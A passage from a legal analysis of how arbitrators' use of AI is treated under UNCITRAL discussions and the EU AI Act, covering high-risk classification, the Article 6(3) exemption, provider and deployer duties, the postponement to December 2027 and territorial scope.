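According to the programme, some arbitrators asked for the parties' agreement before using AI, others disclosed their use of it in the award, and some did neither. The panel was to consider guidance for arbitrators on topics including disclosure, AI-assisted decision-making and confidentiality. The working group would use the discussion to recommend possible future work to the full Commission, so the colloquium created no rule that a court could apply.

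Leaua (2026), a speaker in *UNCITRAL Colloquium on the Use of AI in Dispute Resolution*, proposed extending arbitrators' duties of independence and impartiality to their relationship with AI. Under "cognitive independence", arbitrators could not delegate reasoning to AI. Leaua also proposed that only humans decide cases in which the parties ask for a ruling based on fairness instead of law.

Cognitive independence would give a challenger a clearer ground than "the arbitral procedure". Arbitrators already declare at the start of a case whether they are independent of the parties, and the same declaration could cover AI. But a losing party would have just as much trouble proving a breach, because an arbitrator's dependence on a chatbot, unlike a shareholding or a past appointment, leaves no public record.

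The working group's formal decisions that week concerned other matters. According to FICA (2026), a dispute resolution organisation that sent observers, the working group adopted amendments to the Model Law on enforcing electronic awards. CPR's *UNCITRAL Working Group II Examines Enforcement Questions Surrounding Electronic Arbitral Awards* describes states that wanted to keep the Convention's exceptions narrow while helping international commerce. Such states are more likely to support guidance for arbitrators than a new ground for refusing to enforce awards.

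## How the EU AI Act treats AI used in arbitration

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, imposes duties on those who supply certain AI systems and those who use them at work, whether or not anything goes wrong. Courts, by contrast, review an arbitrator's use of AI only after the award, and only if a party complains. The heaviest duties under the Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for arbitrators. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

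### How the Act reaches a tribunal

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a court or other judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside the courts). Recital 61, an explanatory note in the Act, limits this second group to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Arbitration qualifies because an award, unlike a mediator's proposal, binds both sides.

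A high-risk system is legal if its supplier and its users meet the requirements. A system used in the pump dispute can be high-risk even though the dispute is between two companies. Some entries in Annex III cover only systems that assess individuals, but point 8(a) has no such limit.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest explanation of point 8(a). According to the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. Under arbitration law, an arbitrator who instructs an AI tool closely and checks every line of its draft has a good argument that they made the decision personally, but the tool is still high-risk.

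The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the German Arbitration Institute (DIS) expected a final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In the European Commission's reading, a system must meet one of four conditions:

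- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from past patterns of decision-making, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing, before the assessment begins.

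The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It cannot do so simply by adding a requirement that a human check the output.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour. A tool that scores witnesses for credibility would probably do this, so its provider could not claim the exemption by arguing that the score plays only a small part in the award.

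The Commission also assesses linked components together. One of the roughly 20 software agents in the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator might only sort exhibits. That agent would qualify for the exemption on its own, but not as part of a system that then drafts the award.

### The Commission's examples

The Commission's examples concern courts, but it applies them to arbitration too.

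| What the system does | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a decision or its reasoning, even for small claims | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Selects or summarises the key arguments in a hearing transcript | May be high-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside point 8(a) |
| Searches a legal database by keyword or area of law | Outside point 8(a) |
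| Searches the evidence and builds a chronology without drawing conclusions | Outside point 8(a) |
| Summarises published judgments in a public database | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a finished decision | Exempt |
| Compares a finished draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt |

Whether a legal research tool counts as high-risk under the Act depends on what the user enters. If an arbitrator searches for "late notice of defects", the tool is acting as a search engine and is not high-risk. If the arbitrator uploads a party's submission and the tool chooses the relevant judgments, the use is high-risk. This distinction is sensible because in the second case the software decides which facts matter.

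The Commission's treatment of chronologies is less convincing. It regards a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence as organising facts, provided the tool does not evaluate them. But a chronology that omits the failed steel test suggests a cause without stating a conclusion.

The last exemption in the table is the most useful one for arbitrators. It covers a tool that points out that a draft finding never mentions the footnote on unfiltered seawater, but not one that suggests how the arbitrator should resolve the point. A tool that argues the opposite case on the law is harder to classify. The Commission accepts systems that flag errors in finished work but not ones that offer a substantially different solution, and a good counterargument could do either.

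The post on Wolters Kluwer's blog claims that the EU has drawn the "identical line" to the one in the post's three-tier reading of the ICC's rules on secretaries. The two lines are close on transcription and on drafting reasons, but they differ on the tasks between those two. The post treats a chronology as generative work that an arbitrator must disclose, while the Commission leaves it outside the high-risk class. The post would also let an arbitrator ask AI for a memorandum on the law, which the Commission would probably call high-risk if the tool applied the law to the case. Under the post's reading, AI may not do decisional work, whereas the Act permits it on conditions.

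### Tools that nobody sold for deciding cases

The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A general chatbot is therefore not high-risk under point 8(a) if its provider does not present it as a tool for deciding disputes. The draft also excludes systems intended for the parties and their lawyers. A company could sell a research assistant to law firms without it being classified as high-risk, but the same software would be high-risk if the company marketed it to tribunals.

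Arbitrators often come from law firms and already have such tools on their computers. Article 25 closes part of this gap by placing the provider's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. An arbitrator who regularly used a chatbot to draft findings might fall under this article. It is much less clear that a single prompt changes a system's purpose, and few arbitrators would expect a question about corrosion to make them a provider.

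### What providers and deployers must do

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority in the course of professional activity. If a company sells a tool for drafting awards and the presiding arbitrator subscribes to it, the company is the provider and the arbitrator is the deployer.

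| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and instructions, assess conformity with the Act and register the system | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months |

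Article 14, on human oversight, mainly places duties on providers. They must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Better design can help, for instance by linking each statement in a draft to a page of the record, but it cannot make an arbitrator read that page. A sole arbitrator would also be both the deployer and the person overseeing the system, so nobody else would be there to notice careless oversight.

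The Act's duty to keep logs could produce evidence of how a tribunal used AI, which losing parties usually lack. But the Act gives regulators, not the parties, access to the logs, and the six-month minimum for keeping them may end before anyone challenges the award.

Deployers must also tell individuals when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The plant and the pump maker are companies, so this duty would not require the tribunal to tell them. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A company might argue that an unfair procedure meets this test, but national law can restrict the right, and protecting the secrecy of deliberations would be an obvious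 reason to do so.

EU law addresses human review more directly in consumer disputes. Under 2025 amendments to the directive on consumer dispute resolution, a body that makes decisions by automated means must inform the parties, who can then ask for a human to review the outcome. Parties to commercial cases under ICC or LCIA rules have no equivalent right.

### The letter from sixteen institutions

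On 23 July, sixteen international arbitration institutions (2026) sent the Commission a joint letter about who should carry these duties. The version that Scherer and Pavlovskaya published a week earlier had ten signatories, including the ICC and the LCIA. The six that joined later include Ciarb, the World Bank's investment arbitration centre (ICSID) and the AAA's international division.

The draft guidelines list commercial arbitration institutions as examples of the "ADR bodies" whose use of AI falls under point 8(a). The institutions object that they administer cases and do not decide them, so the duties could fall on the wrong actor. They compare themselves to court administration bodies, which the Commission leaves outside point 8(a). They ask the Commission to apply the high-risk classification to systems used by or for a tribunal in deciding a case, not to those an institution uses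 for administration. They also ask it to correct its description of investment disputes as "between businesses", since the respondent is typically a state.

The main request is reasonable, and the Commission could easily grant it because its own examples already exclude transcription and the assignment of cases. But the letter probably overstates the danger. Calling the LCIA an ADR body does not make it a provider or a deployer. If the presiding arbitrator in the pump case subscribes to a drafting tool, the LCIA has neither supplied nor used it. Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) suggests that institutions might still have to consider safeguards for AI use by arbitrators under their rules, but it is hard to find a basis for that in the Act's definitions.

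The law firm's other concern is better founded. Institutions also make rulings, for example on whether the parties appear to have agreed to arbitrate or whether to remove an arbitrator. If the ICC Court used AI to find patterns in its past rulings and apply them to a new challenge, that would look much more like judging than like administrative work such as sending invoices. The Commission has hinted at how it might treat such cases, saying that its view of a system that assigns cases to judges could change if the system also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction.

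The post on Wolters Kluwer's blog, whose author made the same argument to the Commission, opposes any exemption based on an institution's status. It argues that an institution offering an AI decision tool is the provider and the human who reviews the output is the deployer. It is clearly right about the provider. The AAA had its AI Arbitrator built with McKinsey's help and offers it under its own name, which fits the definition of a provider. The letter's wording would not exempt the tool either, because the system drafts awards for an arbitrator who is deciding a case. Still, the letter describes institutions as administrators, and one of its signatories now sells AI-drafted decisions.

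The second half is more doubtful. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's November guidelines on another part of the Act define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. The AAA designs the procedure for its service, and its software picks the arbitrator, who does not decide whether to use AI. The AAA therefore looks like a deployer as well as the provider. It would then have to ensure that its reviewers had the training, authority and support to oversee the system, and a regulator could ask whether a review period of five business days is long enough.

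Aceris Law considers it unclear whether the Act covers the AI Arbitrator, partly because a human finalises the award. The Commission's draft guidelines largely remove the doubt about human involvement. Under them, human review does not change a system's classification, and systems that draft decisions in small claims are not exempt. It is still unclear whether the service has enough connection with the EU for the Act to apply.

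### The postponement to December 2027

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that moved the date, came into force on 27 July 2026. The date was moved partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards had appeared. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date does not depend on the remaining standards, so companies should not count on another extension.

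The Wolters Kluwer post says the high-risk classification already applies and only the duties come later. This seems wrong, because the postponed part of the Act includes the classification rules.

A transitional rule may matter more than the date, because the Act will cover a high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A drafting tool for arbitrators that a company launches in the EU in November 2027 could avoid the duties until its design changes significantly. Providers often replace the models inside their products, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

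The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, though those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A mark stored in a file's metadata can disappear when an arbitrator pastes the text into another document. If a losing party did find a mark in an award, it would show only that AI produced some of the text, which would not be enough under the Hague court's test in Yukos.

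### Tribunals outside the EU

The Act's rules on its geographical scope, in Article 2, do not mention the seat of an arbitration. They cover:

- providers that market a system or put it into service in the EU, wherever they are based
- deployers that are established or located in the EU
- providers and deployers elsewhere, if the system's output is used in the EU

The pump case has its seat in London, outside the EU. If the presiding arbitrator works from Paris, the Act still applies to that arbitrator as a deployer. If all three arbitrators work in London, the Act applies to them only if the AI's output is used in the EU.

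The Act does not define "used". On a narrow reading, arbitrators use an AI draft where they work on it, so a tribunal working in London uses it there. On a broad reading, a winner who enforces an award containing the draft against a bank account in Madrid is using the output in the EU. Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which would help a tribunal that had no reason to expect enforcement there. But the winner can seek enforcement wherever the loser has assets, and the arbitrators may not know where those are when they use the tool. They would be prudent to assume that the Act applies if either party is based in the EU or has known assets there.

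A seat in Paris does not settle whether the Act applies. Three arbitrators in Singapore who decide a Paris-seated ICC case are not located in the EU, but their award may well count as output used in the EU because French courts supervise it.

### Regulating the system and regulating the arbitrator

| | EU AI Act | Non-delegation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | A system, its provider and its users | One arbitrator's conduct in one case |
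| Effect of human review | Required, but the system remains high-risk | May show that the arbitrator decided |
| Effect of the parties' consent | None | May allow the arbitrator more help |
| Enforced by | National regulators | Courts and, during the case, the arbitral institution |
| Sanction | Fines | Annulment, refusal of enforcement or removal of the arbitrator |

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, which probably include arbitrators in sole practice, the maximum is the lower of the two.

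Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira argue in *Clashing Frameworks* that the Act upsets a long-standing balance between party autonomy, flexible procedure and regulation, because the EU had previously shown restraint towards commercial arbitration. They have a point about autonomy, since the plant and the pump maker can agree that their arbitrators may use a particular drafting tool but cannot agree to exempt it from the Act.

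The use of AI in an award can also breach the non-delegation rule without breaching the Act, or the reverse. If the presiding arbitrator asks a general chatbot whether the steel was below grade and copies the answer, the arbitrator plainly breaches the personal mandate, but the chatbot's provider has probably done nothing wrong under Annex III. If the arbitrator instead uses a tool that selects precedents for tribunals, and its provider never assessed its conformity with the Act, the provider has broken the Act. The arbitrator has still decided the case personally if they read every judgment, looked for others and wrote the finding alone.

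Recital 61 is the part of the Act closest to the non-delegation rule. It states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but that sentence is about judges, and recitals do not create duties. No article bans software from deciding an arbitration, although a system that nobody could effectively oversee would breach Article 14.

The Act does not make an award invalid if the arbitrators used a non-compliant system. A losing party might argue in an EU court that the breach offends public policy, citing *Eco Swiss*, a 1999 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated European competition law as a matter of public policy when national courts review awards. But that case concerned the legality of what the award gave effect to, whereas a missing conformity assessment concerns the tool the tribunal used. If the arbitrators checked the tool's output and reached their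 own decision, a court would have little reason to annul the award.
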